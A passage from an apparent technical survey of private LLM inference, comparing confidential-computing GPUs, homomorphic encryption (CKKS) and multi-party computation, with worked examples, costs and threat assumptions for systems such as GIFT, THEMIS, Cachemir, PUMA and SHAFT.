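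Shi and colleagues do not try to prevent side channels such as timing, attempts to overload the server, or wrong results. A compromised scheduler could therefore delay Bob's request or run the kernels in an order that produces nonsense, as long as no kernel mixes data from different owners. The scheduler's count of encrypted tokens also reveals the length of each prompt and answer.

The system also requires a scheduler that can work without reading users' text. Any component that reads prompts, such as a safety filter, would have to run inside the monitor or as a kernel with its own rule, and each one makes the trusted part of the system larger.

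### Confidential GPUs and attestation

Plain GIFT requires trust in the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. The provider controls both. Confidential computing instead requires trust in the manufacturers of the processor and the GPU.

The processor runs the server in a virtual machine whose memory it encrypts with keys that the provider never has. It also computes and signs a fingerprint of the loaded software, a step called *attestation*. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, including whether confidential mode is on. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, notes that the virtual machine must check this report before trusting the GPU, since the provider could have attached a different device. The user's software checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that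 the fingerprint matches the expected software. It sends the prompt only after these checks pass, through an encrypted channel that ends inside the virtual machine. Data also travels encrypted between CPU and GPU and between GPUs.

This protects the prompt only if the attested software doesn't leak it. If the software wrote every prompt to a log outside the virtual machine, the signatures would still be valid. Someone therefore has to inspect the software behind the fingerprint, which is hard if it has millions of lines. GIFT-CC keeps vLLM and its libraries, about 3.6 million lines, outside the protected machine. The code still inside includes a small Linux system with about a million lines, Nvidia's GPU driver with 1.4 million, and the monitor.

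Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs the larger models behind Apple's AI features, also limits what the software can do. Apple designed its servers to be stateless, meaning that they use the data in a request only to answer it and keep none of it afterwards. Shi and colleagues add that Apple strips down the operating system and leaves few management interfaces through which an administrator could intervene. The user still has to trust the serving software, and the design works only on Apple hardware.

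Ensuring that a server keeps no user data is hard. For example, llama.cpp left prompts in memory. Erasing the KV cache after each answer also slows long conversations, because the server has to process them again from the beginning at every turn.

### What confidential mode costs

Published slowdowns from confidential mode range from almost nothing to more than a third. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same models on the same machine with the mode on and off. On one GPU, most of the slowdown came from a delay of about 12 microseconds each time the CPU launched work on the GPU. A vLLM decode step launched work about 185 times, which added 2.3 ms. With eight requests on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, the step grew from 4.5 to 6.8 ms, and throughput fell by 33%.

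This delay adds to a in the formula for step time and does not change b. If a larger batch takes 15 ms per step, the same 2.3 ms adds only about 15%. Dedicated servers and confidential mode are therefore a poor combination for small customers, since both have the highest relative overhead when batches are small.

Recording the launches in CUDA graphs removes most of the delay. In a simplified test program, confidential mode made a step 2.4 times as long without graphs and 1.04 times as long with one graph for the whole step. Confidential mode also slowed the standard version of SGLang, which normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. The GPU had to wait for the copy, and throughput fell by 34 to 39%. A patched version that did the copying in the background lost less than 1% in most tests.

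Models that run on several GPUs also lose time because the traffic between the GPUs is encrypted, which made that traffic about 10% slower. For the 229-billion-parameter model with answers of 2,048 tokens, the loss in repeated runs was 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%, because prefill involves the most traffic between GPUs and makes up more of the work when answers are short.

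Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), researchers at Mozilla, found a slowdown that users would notice on an older GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The first token took 22% longer with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and 28% longer with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Throughput was 15.0% and 17.5% lower, respectively, than on the ordinary server. The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential server's throughput. The larger model also reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. The researchers did not examine the causes, so an untuned server could explain part of the slowdown.

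*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a performance loss of 4 to 8% on an H100, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. It also measured a loss of less than 10% for Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on protected CPUs without a GPU, compared with unprotected CPUs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss also shrinks with larger batches and longer prompts on the newer H200.

| Measurement | Hardware | Lost throughput |
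|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | four or eight B200s, long answers | 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard SGLang | one B200 | 34–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | 15–17.5% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | CPUs only | under 10% |

### How far to trust the hardware

Confidential hardware has had its own flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists attacks on Nvidia GPUs, published between 2022 and 2024, that used electromagnetic signals, shared caches or injected code. It also notes a wide range of CPU vulnerabilities, which manufacturers have to fix with firmware and microcode updates. Not all of these attacks targeted confidential mode, but they show that operators have to keep the hardware's own software up to date and that users should check its version in the attestation report.

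Physical attacks are a bigger gap. Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated ones, such as opening the chip package to probe its connections. *PAL\*M* also excludes attacks that attach devices to the memory bus or physically swap GPUs. The provider has the machines in its building, so it is well placed to carry out these attacks, even though confidential computing is supposed to keep it out. The technology protects well against a curious administrator or an intruder who has taken over the operating system, but much less against a provider prepared to tamper with its own hardware.

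### Other users inside the protected machine

Hiding inputs from the provider doesn't isolate users from each other. If the law firm and its rival share one confidential server running ordinary vLLM, the provider's administrators can't read the firm's contract, but the rival can still detect it by timing a shared prefix cache.

Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia disables detailed GPU timing measurements in confidential mode to prevent side channels. This affects programs inside the protected machine, but a customer can still time responses over the network without those measurements.

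If vLLM runs inside the protected virtual machine, a bug in it can still send Alice's data to Bob through his own encrypted channel. Attestation would not detect the bug, because it only confirms that the server is running the version the provider announced. GIFT-CC avoids such leaks by treating vLLM as untrusted and tracking ownership within the protected machine.

A provider can instead start a separate confidential virtual machine, with its own GPU, for each customer. This keeps out both the provider and other customers without ownership rules, but the customer pays for the loss of batching with other customers' requests as well as for confidential mode. For the firm with eight requests in progress, the lost batching means about 6.2 times the machine time per token, while well-tuned confidential mode adds only a few per cent.

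## Inference on homomorphically encrypted inputs

Confidential hardware protects a prompt only while the hardware is secure, but homomorphic encryption keeps the prompt private even if the provider's machines are compromised. The user encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the result. Each user has a separate key, so one user's text can't turn up in another's answer. This is much slower than ordinary inference. One system from 2026 takes about a minute and a half to generate each token with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, roughly 12,000 times as long as an ordinary server.

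### Who holds the keys

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, describe the usual arrangement. Their system, THEMIS, works in four steps:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, the list of 4,096 numbers that represents it in the model. It encrypts these numbers with a secret key that never leaves the device.
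2. It sends the server the ciphertexts and a set of *evaluation keys*, which allow the server to compute on the ciphertexts but not to decrypt them.
3. The server runs the model. It can read the weights, but everything computed from the prompt stays encrypted.
4. The server returns an encrypted result, and the device decrypts it.

The first step requires the user to have the embedding table, which is part of the model. Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025), in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, point out that the server should do the lookup on encrypted token numbers instead. The user's need for the table doesn't matter if the model's weights are public, as Llama's are.

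Fan and colleagues assume a provider that follows the protocol but may study everything it receives. A provider that broke the protocol could run a different model or return nonsense, and the scheme would not alert the user. The prompt's length and the running time are public.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Most of these systems use CKKS, an encryption scheme named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. A CKKS ciphertext holds a long list of numbers in positions called *slots*, and the usual settings give it 32,768 of them. The server can do three things with a ciphertext:

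- add it to another one, slot by slot;
- multiply it, slot by slot, by another ciphertext or by a list of readable numbers such as weights;
- *rotate* it, which shifts every number by the same number of slots and moves those that fall off one end to the other.

One multiplication processes 32,768 pairs of numbers, so much of the engineering is *packing*, or arranging a model's numbers in the slots. The server can't compare two encrypted numbers or choose its next step based on the value of one.

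CKKS is approximate because encryption adds a little random noise and the scheme stores fractions as scaled whole numbers. With a scale of 1,000, for example, 1.5 becomes 1,500 and 2.0 becomes 2,000. Their product is 3,000,000, so the server divides by 1,000 to restore the original scale, and the result, 3,000, represents 3.0.

Each such division uses up one *level*. A ciphertext's whole numbers are remainders modulo a number about 1,500 to 1,760 bits long, which is the product of many smaller primes. Each division removes one prime, and when only one is left, the server can't multiply any more. Additions and rotations use no levels. The number of levels used depends on how many multiplications must be done in sequence, not on the number of slots or separate products. Computing x⁸ takes three levels, one each for x², x⁴ and x⁸, while a thousand independent products take one level in total.

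A language model needs far more multiplications in sequence than a ciphertext allows, so the server must periodically *bootstrap* the ciphertext, which restores its levels without decrypting it. The system in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) generates text with Llama-3-8B. Its bootstrapping gives a ciphertext 13 levels and takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that each layer needs on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

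Bootstrapping matters less when the server reads a whole prompt at once. In *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (2026), Gong, Yao and colleagues measured bootstrapping at under 5% of the running time for BERT-base, an older model with 110 million parameters, and multiplication by the weight matrices at about 64%.

### Multiplying by a matrix

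Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying a list of activations by a matrix of weights. Each result is the sum of one row's products, so the obvious method multiplies the encrypted list by each row and adds up the slots. Adding up slots requires rotations, which are slow. A rotated ciphertext no longer matches the user's secret key, so the server has to convert it back with an evaluation key, a step called *key switching*.

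The diagonal method avoids most of this. Suppose the encrypted list is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the matrix has four rows and four columns, filled row by row with the whole numbers from 1 to 16, so that its second row starts with 5 and its last row with 13.

The server reads the matrix along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edge, and multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the list:

| Rotation | Rotated list | Diagonal | Product |
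|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 6, 11, 16) | (1, 12, 33, 64) |
| 1 | (2, 3, 4, 1) | (2, 7, 12, 13) | (4, 21, 48, 13) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 1, 2) | (3, 8, 9, 14) | (9, 32, 9, 28) |
| 3 | (4, 1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 10, 15) | (16, 5, 20, 45) |

Adding the four products slot by slot gives (30, 70, 110, 150), which is correct. The first row, for example, gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 4×4 = 30. The server used four multiplications and three rotations. The multiplications don't depend on one another, so the whole product takes one level.

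A matrix of width n needs n multiplications and n − 1 rotations. The *baby-step giant-step* method removes most of the rotations by sharing them. In the example, the server rotates the list by one place and uses that copy twice, once for the second diagonal and once for the fourth. It then adds the last two products together and rotates their sum by two places in a single step. For this to work, the server shifts the readable diagonals in advance, which takes hardly any time. The number of rotations then falls from n − 1 to about 2√n:

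| Width | Multiplications | Rotations, plain diagonals | Rotations, baby-step giant-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 64 | 64 | 63 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 62 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,095 | 126 |

These counts assume a square matrix and a list that exactly fills the ciphertext. Garimella and colleagues counted the rotations for a Llama 3 matrix that expands 4,096 activations to 14,336. The row-by-row method took 24,579 rotations and baby-step giant-step took 272.

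A prompt has many tokens, so packing several diagonals into each ciphertext saves more key switches. Moon, Yoo and colleagues used this in *THOR* to compute the queries, keys and values of a BERT-base layer with 180 key switches, where an earlier system needed 2,612.

The server must also convert each diagonal of the weight matrices into the same format as a ciphertext, which makes a 16-bit weight about 110 times larger. It can store the converted weights, which takes hundreds of gigabytes for Llama-3-8B, or convert them again during each run. Fan and colleagues adapted THOR's method to Llama-3-8B and found that converting weights had become the main bottleneck. THEMIS reuses each converted diagonal for several input ciphertexts. This and fewer changes of packing cut the time for a 128-token prompt from 1,651.9 to 366.4 seconds on an Nvidia H100.

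### Replacing softmax, GELU and normalisation

The remaining operations in a language model are small but hard to compute on encrypted data, because the server can only add and multiply. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, needs exponentials and a division. Normalisation divides by a square root. GELU, which BERT applies to activations between matrix multiplications, cannot be computed exactly with any fixed number of additions and multiplications. The server therefore approximates these functions with polynomials.

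A polynomial is accurate only on the interval for which somebody designed it. For small x, the exponential function is close to 1 + x + x²/2. At x = −1 this gives 0.5 instead of 0.37, which is already poor, and at x = −4 it gives 5 instead of 0.02. A wider interval or a smaller error requires a polynomial of higher degree. Fan and colleagues give a bound for the degree d that is sufficient:

d ≥ h · (C/τ)^(1/s),

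where h is half the width of the interval, τ is the largest error allowed, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the interval doubles this degree. A higher degree requires more multiplications and, eventually, more levels. Degree 127, which Garimella and colleagues used for GELU, takes at least seven levels.

Moon and colleagues divide the scores before softmax and correct for it afterwards, so the polynomial for the exponential has to be accurate only on a small interval. For example, the softmax of the scores 0 and −4 is (0.982, 0.018). Dividing the scores by four gives 0 and −1, so the polynomial has to be accurate only between −1 and 0. The softmax of these scores is (0.731, 0.269). Squaring both numbers and dividing each square by the sum of the squares has the same effect as doubling the scores, and gives (0.881, 0.119). Doing this again gives (0.982, 0.018), the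 softmax of the original scores.

The divisions also need a replacement. To find 1/0.5, the server starts with x = 0.5 and repeatedly multiplies x by 2 − x, getting 0.75, 0.94 and then 0.996, which approach 1. The product of the factors it used, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.0625, is 1.992, close to the correct answer of 2. Normalisation uses a similar iteration for the square root. For GELU, Moon and colleagues apply a polynomial of degree 31, then another of degree 27 to correct the first.

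A single unusually large activation increases the computation needed, because the server can't tell which slot contains it and has to use the wide interval for all of them. Fan and colleagues describe two remedies that earlier researchers combined for encrypted Llama models. In one, the server puts a fixed piece of public text before every prompt. The first tokens tend to produce the largest values, so those values then occur in the public text instead of the prompt. The other remedy mixes activations that are always large with smaller ones. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns (10, 0) into (7.1, 7.1). Where possible, the provider builds the mixing into the weights beforehand, so it adds no encrypted computation.

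The intervals are measured on sample texts, and a new prompt may produce activations outside them. Fan and colleagues compared two collections of general English text and found that their largest activations typically had a ratio of 1.0, but some layers deviated, so they add safety margins. An operator who serves unusual text, such as computer code or another language, would need to measure the intervals again.

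With good polynomials, the loss of accuracy is small. Yu and colleagues replaced the functions in Llama-3-8B with polynomials and tested the model without further training. *Perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed at 8.83 on Wikipedia articles. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy was 71.57%, compared with 71.32% for the original model. The MRPC result is weaker evidence than it looks, because always answering "yes" would score about two thirds.

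However, the replacements don't carry over from one model to another. Yu and colleagues found that the softmax polynomials of two earlier systems, NEXUS and MOAI, fail on Llama-3-8B because that model's scores cover a much wider range.

Removing a function altogether saves far more time and does more damage. Garimella and colleagues trained versions of the small GPT-2 model on program code, with and without GELU. Without it, two consecutive matrix multiplications can be merged into one:

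| Version of the layer | Encrypted time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| With GELU | 62.2 s | 2.69 |
| Without GELU | 14.9 s | 3.38 |
| Without GELU, matrices merged | 5.4 s | 3.34 |

Most of the saving comes from bootstrapping that the shorter version no longer needs.

### What separate keys prevent

If a faulty server adds Alice's ciphertext to Bob's, neither key decrypts the sum to anything meaningful. If it sends Alice's ciphertext to Bob, his key decrypts it to noise. A bug like the one that gave Bob a greeting meant for Alice can therefore still ruin an answer, but it can't reveal one user's answer to another. The same applies to model files altered to copy data between users in a batch.

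Homomorphic encryption also prevents other users' requests from affecting a result through rounding. The server computes on ciphertexts using whole-number arithmetic modulo fixed primes, and such sums come out the same in any order, so that part needs no batch-invariant kernels. The same prompt can still give slightly different scores on two occasions because each encryption adds fresh noise, but other users don't affect this variation.

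Content can't change the timing either, because the server performs the same operations whatever the slots contain. Encrypting the same text twice gives two ciphertexts that look unrelated. If the law firm's rival encrypts its copy of the draft contract, the server can't match it with the firm's, so no cache hit can occur. A server can still safely share cached keys and values for a public text that precedes every prompt, as in the remedy for large activations.

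A user whose request waits behind another can still measure how long that request took and so estimate the length of its prompt. When generating text, the simplest arrangement is for the user's device to choose each token, because finding the highest of Llama 3's 128,256 token scores requires comparisons that the server can't make directly. The device decrypts the scores, picks a token and sends it back encrypted, so the server can count the tokens and learn the length of the answer.

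As with salts, one key for a whole legal-research service would not separate its customers from each other. Each customer needs their own key, and the service must not decrypt on their behalf. The provider also cannot read prompts for its own purposes, so any abuse check must run on ciphertexts too.

### What separate keys do to batching

Ordinary servers save time by batching requests from different users. An encrypted server can't put two users' inputs into one ciphertext, because all of a ciphertext's slots are encrypted under one key, so a single request has to fill them.

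Packing several tokens into one ciphertext works for long prompts but not for decoding. A token in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations, so eight tokens fill a ciphertext, but a decode step processes only one new token and would leave seven eighths of the slots empty. Yu and colleagues fill the empty slots with copies of that token and use each copy for a different part of the matrix multiplication. This reduced the rotations for one matrix from 252 to 52 and the time on a CPU from 26.5 to 1.3 seconds.

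Other systems fill the slots with many inputs from the same user. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MOAI*, report an average of 2.36 minutes per input for a batch run on BERT-base. If each input has 128 tokens and the batch uses one slot per token, as Yu and colleagues assume in their comparison, the batch contains 256 inputs and takes about ten hours. This works for a hospital that wants to classify 256 letters overnight but not for a patient with one question, and the provider can't fill the rest of the batch with other patients' questions.

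Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) report in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that NEXUS took 52 seconds per token when averaged over a batch of 32, and about 28 minutes per token for a single request.

Separate keys also take up memory. Gong and colleagues found that encrypted BERT-base with 128 tokens needs 0.67 GB for activations, 10.64 GB for weights and 20.45 GB for one user's evaluation keys. Users can share the weights but not the keys, so four users' keys alone would exceed the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

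### Systems and their speed

| System | Model and input | Hardware | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base, 128 tokens | one GPU | 10.4 min | close to the original on MRPC |
| MOAI | BERT-base | one GPU | 2.36 min, averaged over a batch | no figure |
| AEGIS | BERT-base, 128 tokens | four A100s | 3.2 min | 92.3% on SST-2 |
| AEGIS | BERT-base, 2,048 tokens | four A100s | 83.9 min | no figure |
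| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | one H100 | 6.1 min | no figure |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B, up to 512 tokens | one A100 | 1.6 min per token | perplexity unchanged |
| FESC | 12-layer Mamba-2, 2,048 tokens | one A100 | 77.3 min | close to the original |

In these tests, THOR, AEGIS and FESC only classify text. BERT-base reads a text and returns a label, such as whether a film review is positive (the SST-2 task). THEMIS runs a model that can generate text, but its 6.1 minutes cover one pass over the prompt, which produces at most the first token of an answer. Cachemir generates text one token at a time and keeps an encrypted KV cache. At its speed, a 200-token answer would take more than five hours. EncryptedLLM, presented at ICML in 2025, also evaluates its model on ciphertexts alone, using GPUs, and was tested on 128-token inputs.

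AEGIS, published by Gong and colleagues in April 2026, spreads the work over several GPUs. The usual method gives each GPU some of the primes, but every key switch needs all of them, so the GPUs constantly exchange data. Under this method, going from one GPU to two increased the running time from 1,617 to 2,531 seconds. AEGIS keeps the parts that a key switch needs on the same GPU and exchanges the rest while other work is running. With AEGIS, four GPUs ran up to 3.86 times as fast as one.

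AEGIS's running time grows faster than the input length because attention compares every token with every other. Going from 128 to 2,048 tokens multiplies the length by 16 and the time by 26. The accuracy on SST-2 is weak evidence of accuracy on inputs of that length, since the test consists of single sentences.

*FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) avoids attention by using a Mamba-2 model, which carries a running summary from token to token, so the work grows in proportion to the input's length. For 2,048 tokens, FESC took 77.3 minutes on one A100, slightly less than AEGIS took on four, and 36.0 minutes on four, though the two systems ran different models. FESC isn't purely homomorphic, because the user's device and the server use secret sharing to jointly compute the functions that are hard to compute under encryption.

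### Compared with ordinary inference

The ordinary times are rough estimates for the same models on one GPU. The Cachemir estimate, 8 ms, is the time an A100 takes to read the model's 16 GB of weights from memory. The THEMIS estimate scales down the 156 ms that Sun and Xiao measured for 2,048 tokens on an L40S, a slower GPU than the H100. The BERT and Mamba-2 times are assumptions, deliberately on the slow side.

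| System | Encrypted | Ordinary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | 626 s | 5 ms | 125,000 |
| MOAI | 142 s, averaged | 5 ms | 28,000 |
| AEGIS, 128 tokens | 193 s on four GPUs | 5 ms | 39,000 |
| THEMIS | 366 s | 10 ms | 37,000 |
| Cachemir | 97 s per token | 8 ms | 12,000 |
| FESC | 4,638 s | 50 ms | 93,000 |

These ratios agree with the review by Das and colleagues, which covers 62 private inference systems and puts the slowdown at three to five orders of magnitude. The ratios compare waiting times, and the difference in machine time is larger. If 32 people share an ordinary decode step that takes 12 ms, each token uses about 0.4 ms of GPU time, and Cachemir's 97 seconds is about 250,000 times as much.

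The ratios can't be used to rank the systems. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems in their review and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. The THEMIS time leaves out encryption on the user's device, the MOAI time is an average over a batch, and Yu and colleagues calculated the Cachemir time by adding up separate timings of each operation. Cachemir's CPU speedups of 67 times over THOR and 49 times over MOAI also rely on THOR and MOAI times calculated from operation counts.

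Faster processors alone won't make encrypted inference as fast as unencrypted inference. Garimella and colleagues found that basic encrypted operations perform only about one integer operation for every ten bytes they fetch from memory, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. They conclude that private inference needs different ways of encoding numbers in CKKS.

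## Inference split between several parties

Secure multi-party computation splits every number between two or three parties, who compute the answer together without any of them seeing the prompt. It handles comparisons and softmax better than homomorphic encryption, in which a single server computes on encrypted data. A seven-billion-parameter model has produced a token in a little over three minutes using multi-party computation. The parties often exchange gigabytes of data per request, and in some of the fastest arrangements the prompt stays secret only if certain parties don't collude.

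### Adding and multiplying shares

*Additive secret sharing* splits a number into random-looking parts, called shares, that add up to it. The parties usually calculate modulo a large number such as 2⁶⁴, but this example uses 100 for simplicity. To share the number 6, a user picks a random number below 100, such as 71, and gives it to one party. The other party gets 35, because 71 + 35 is 106, which is 6 modulo 100. Each share alone is consistent with any secret.

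The parties can add two shared numbers without communicating. Each adds its own shares, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying by a number that everyone knows, such as a public weight, works the same way.

Multiplying two shared numbers is harder, because the product includes terms that combine one party's share with the other's. The usual solution is a *triple* prepared in advance. It consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all shared between the parties. To multiply x by y:

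1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
2. The parties exchange the results and add them up, so both learn d = x − a and e = y − b.
3. Each party computes its share of the product from the formula

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e,

with only one of them adding the last term.

For x = 6, y = 7 and the triple (2, 3, 6), both differences are 4. The result is 6 + 4·3 + 4·2 + 4·4, or 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42. With shares modulo 100, the calculation looks like this:

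| Number | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 6 | 71 | 35 |
| y = 7 | 19 | 88 |
| a = 2 | 50 | 52 |
| b = 3 | 90 | 13 |
| c = 6 | 81 | 25 |
| x − a = 4 | 21 | 83 |
| y − b = 4 | 29 | 75 |
| xy = 42 | 57 | 85 |

Party 1, for example, computes 81 + 4·90 + 4·50 + 16 = 657, which is 57 modulo 100.

Neither party learns anything about x or y from the exchanged differences, because neither knows a or b. This holds only if the parties use each triple once. If they reused a = 2 for x = 9, they would reveal 7 after revealing 4, and both would learn that the second x is 3 larger than the first.

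### Comparisons, GELU and softmax

A party can't tell from its own share whether the secret is positive. Suppose the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. If party 1 holds 71, the secret is 6 if party 2 holds 35, and −14 if party 2 holds 15. To find the sign, the parties have to add their shares bit by bit without revealing the bits, which takes several exchanges of messages. They end up with shares of a bit s, which is 1 if the secret is positive and 0 if not. By computing s·u + (1 − s)·v, they can then choose between u and v without learning which one they chose.

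*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses such comparisons for GELU, which is almost 0 for inputs below −4 and almost equal to its input above 3. In between, it uses a polynomial of degree 3 up to −1.95 and one of degree 6 from there to 3, whereas Garimella and colleagues used a polynomial of degree 127 under homomorphic encryption. The parties compute both polynomials for every activation and then select the right value, so the work doesn't depend on the prompt.

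Softmax requires more communication. Most systems first find the largest score and subtract it from the others, so that the exponentials can't become too large. The parties find the largest of 128 scores by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the 64 winners, and so on, for seven stages. PUMA then approximates eˣ by (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings. At x = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. *MPCFormer* (2022) reports 50.3 GB of traffic for softmax and 14.8 GB for GELU.

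Kei and Chow (2025), in *SHAFT*, avoid the search for the largest score. They build on a method that starts with equal weights and moves towards the softmax in t small steps. In each step, a score's weight y changes by

(x − m)·y / t,

where x is the score and m is the average of all scores under the current weights. For the scores 1 and 0 and four steps, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.563, 0.624, 0.683 and 0.737. The exact value is 0.731. For the scores 10 and 0, the first step already gives impossible weights of 1.125 and −0.125. Language models produce such wide gaps, so the method used to need 128 or 256 steps. SHAFT first limits the scores to a fixed range, which keeps the number of steps small and independent of the prompt's length.

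### Rounds, bytes and preparation

A *round* is an exchange of messages that has to finish before the parties can continue. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a round. The total time is roughly

T = compute time + rounds × round-trip time + bytes / bandwidth.

If a protocol needs 1,000 rounds of communication and sends 5 GB, then on a local network with a round-trip time of 0.3 ms and a speed of 1 Gbps, the rounds take 0.3 seconds and the data transfer takes 40 seconds. On a connection with a round-trip time of 80 ms and a speed of 100 Mbps, the rounds take 80 seconds and the transfer takes 400 seconds.

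Each multiplication adds little traffic, but a model performs a huge number of them. In the number format of EncFormer, a system described below, each of the two parties sends two six-byte numbers per multiplication, or 24 bytes in total. In a model with 12 attention heads, a 128-token input produces 196,608 attention scores per layer, so multiplying each score once takes 4.7 MB of traffic.

Published times may leave out the time spent preparing triples and similar material. SIGMA, a 2024 system, uses a *dealer*, a helper that prepares keys in advance so that two parties can compute comparisons in few rounds. Das and colleagues report that SIGMA takes 23 to 38 seconds per pass on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, but each request uses up 255 to 419 GB of keys. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they project 115 seconds of computation and 1.4 TB of keys, which would take about 20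 minutes to send at 9.4 Gbps.

### Who holds the shares

The protection depends on who the parties are:

| Arrangement | Examples | Assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device and provider | EncFormer, CryptoGen | both follow the protocol | the provider may learn about the prompt or return a wrong answer |
| Two parties and a dealer | SIGMA, SHAFT | the dealer helps neither party | the dealer and one party can read the prompt |
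| Three servers | PUMA | no two servers cooperate | any two can read the prompt |

If the user's device is one of the parties, the provider never holds both shares and has nobody to collude with. But the device has to stay online and send and receive all the traffic, which is difficult on a phone.

A dealer makes the computation faster but knows every triple. In the example above, both parties learn that x − a is 4. If the dealer tells one of them that a is 2, that party can work out that x is 6. Kei and Chow describe SHAFT as a two-party system, but it builds on CrypTen, a library that gets such random material from a third party. Das and colleagues class SHAFT with systems that need a helper.

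PUMA splits each number into three shares and gives every server two of them. Multiplying two numbers takes nine products of one share with another, and at least one server holds both shares for each product. The servers can therefore multiply without triples, and each sends only one masked number. But any two servers together hold all three shares and could read everything, so the three servers have to belong to separate organisations. The user wouldn't notice if two of these organisations pooled their shares afterwards.

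Most systems assume that the parties are *semi-honest*, meaning that they follow the protocol but study everything they receive. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 make this assumption, and only four protect against a party that deviates from the protocol. One of the four is Mosformer (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which is designed for three parties. Its speed in the online phase is comparable to that of semi-honest systems such as SHAFT, but this comparison excludes the preparation beforehand.

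### PUMA and SHAFT in tests

PUMA was the first system to run LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, under multi-party computation. The paper's title gives the time as five minutes. In the published test, Dong and colleagues needed 200 seconds and 1.8 GB of traffic to produce one token from an eight-token prompt, and 365 seconds and 3.9 GB to produce two. At 164 seconds for each further token, a 200-token answer would take about nine hours. The three servers each had 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, and they shared a fast connection with a round-trip time of 0.1 ms.

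PUMA runs models without retraining them. Their scores on three language tasks were within 0.011 of the scores they get without PUMA, and GPT-2's perplexity changed by at most 0.02.

Kei and Chow tested SHAFT on two sizes of BERT, on GPT-2 and on an image model, and report accuracy close to that of the original models. Their conference paper from early 2025 reported 25–41% less traffic than SIGMA at about the same speed. In December 2025, they published corrected figures showing 62–70% less traffic and 1.8–2.4 times the speed. But the correction reduced SHAFT's speed advantage over BumbleBee, which combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, from 4.6–5.3 times to 2.6–3.7 times on a local network.

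### Combining encryption with sharing

A server can multiply encrypted activations by its weights without any communication, while shares suit comparisons. *Hybrid* systems use homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and sharing for the rest. The user's device holds the secret key, and the parties switch between the two forms as follows:

1. The server has an encrypted activation, say 6. It adds a random mask, say 29, to the ciphertext and sends it to the user's device.
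2. The device decrypts it and gets 35. The server keeps −29, which is 71 modulo 100. These are the two shares of 6 from the first example.
3. The parties compute softmax or GELU on the shares.
4. The device encrypts its share of the result and sends it to the server, which adds its own share to the ciphertext.

The mask protects the provider, because activations could reveal something about its weights. The exchange also replaces bootstrapping, since the device returns a fresh ciphertext in step 4.

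*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the traffic of these conversions by packing two lists of activations into one ciphertext. Each slot in a CKKS ciphertext can hold a complex number, which consists of two ordinary numbers, but earlier hybrids used only one of the two. The researchers count 72 ciphertexts converted per layer of BERT-base, compared with 96 for BOLT, an earlier hybrid, and 168 for the system in *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025). EncFormer exceeds the minimum of 48 because it also computes the polynomials for GELU under encryption and sends their results, so that the parties only have to compare and select.

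EncFormer also simplifies the functions, replacing softmax with (x + c)⁵ divided by a constant, which takes three multiplications. Its layer normalisation also divides by a constant and needs no communication. The provider fixes these constants before deployment, so other requests can't affect them, as with static quantisation.

The simplifications require retraining for every task. On three language tasks, BERT-base scored 91.8%, 86.8% and 70.0% under EncFormer, compared with 92.4%, 87.8% and 72.6% for a standard model. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the simplified functions.

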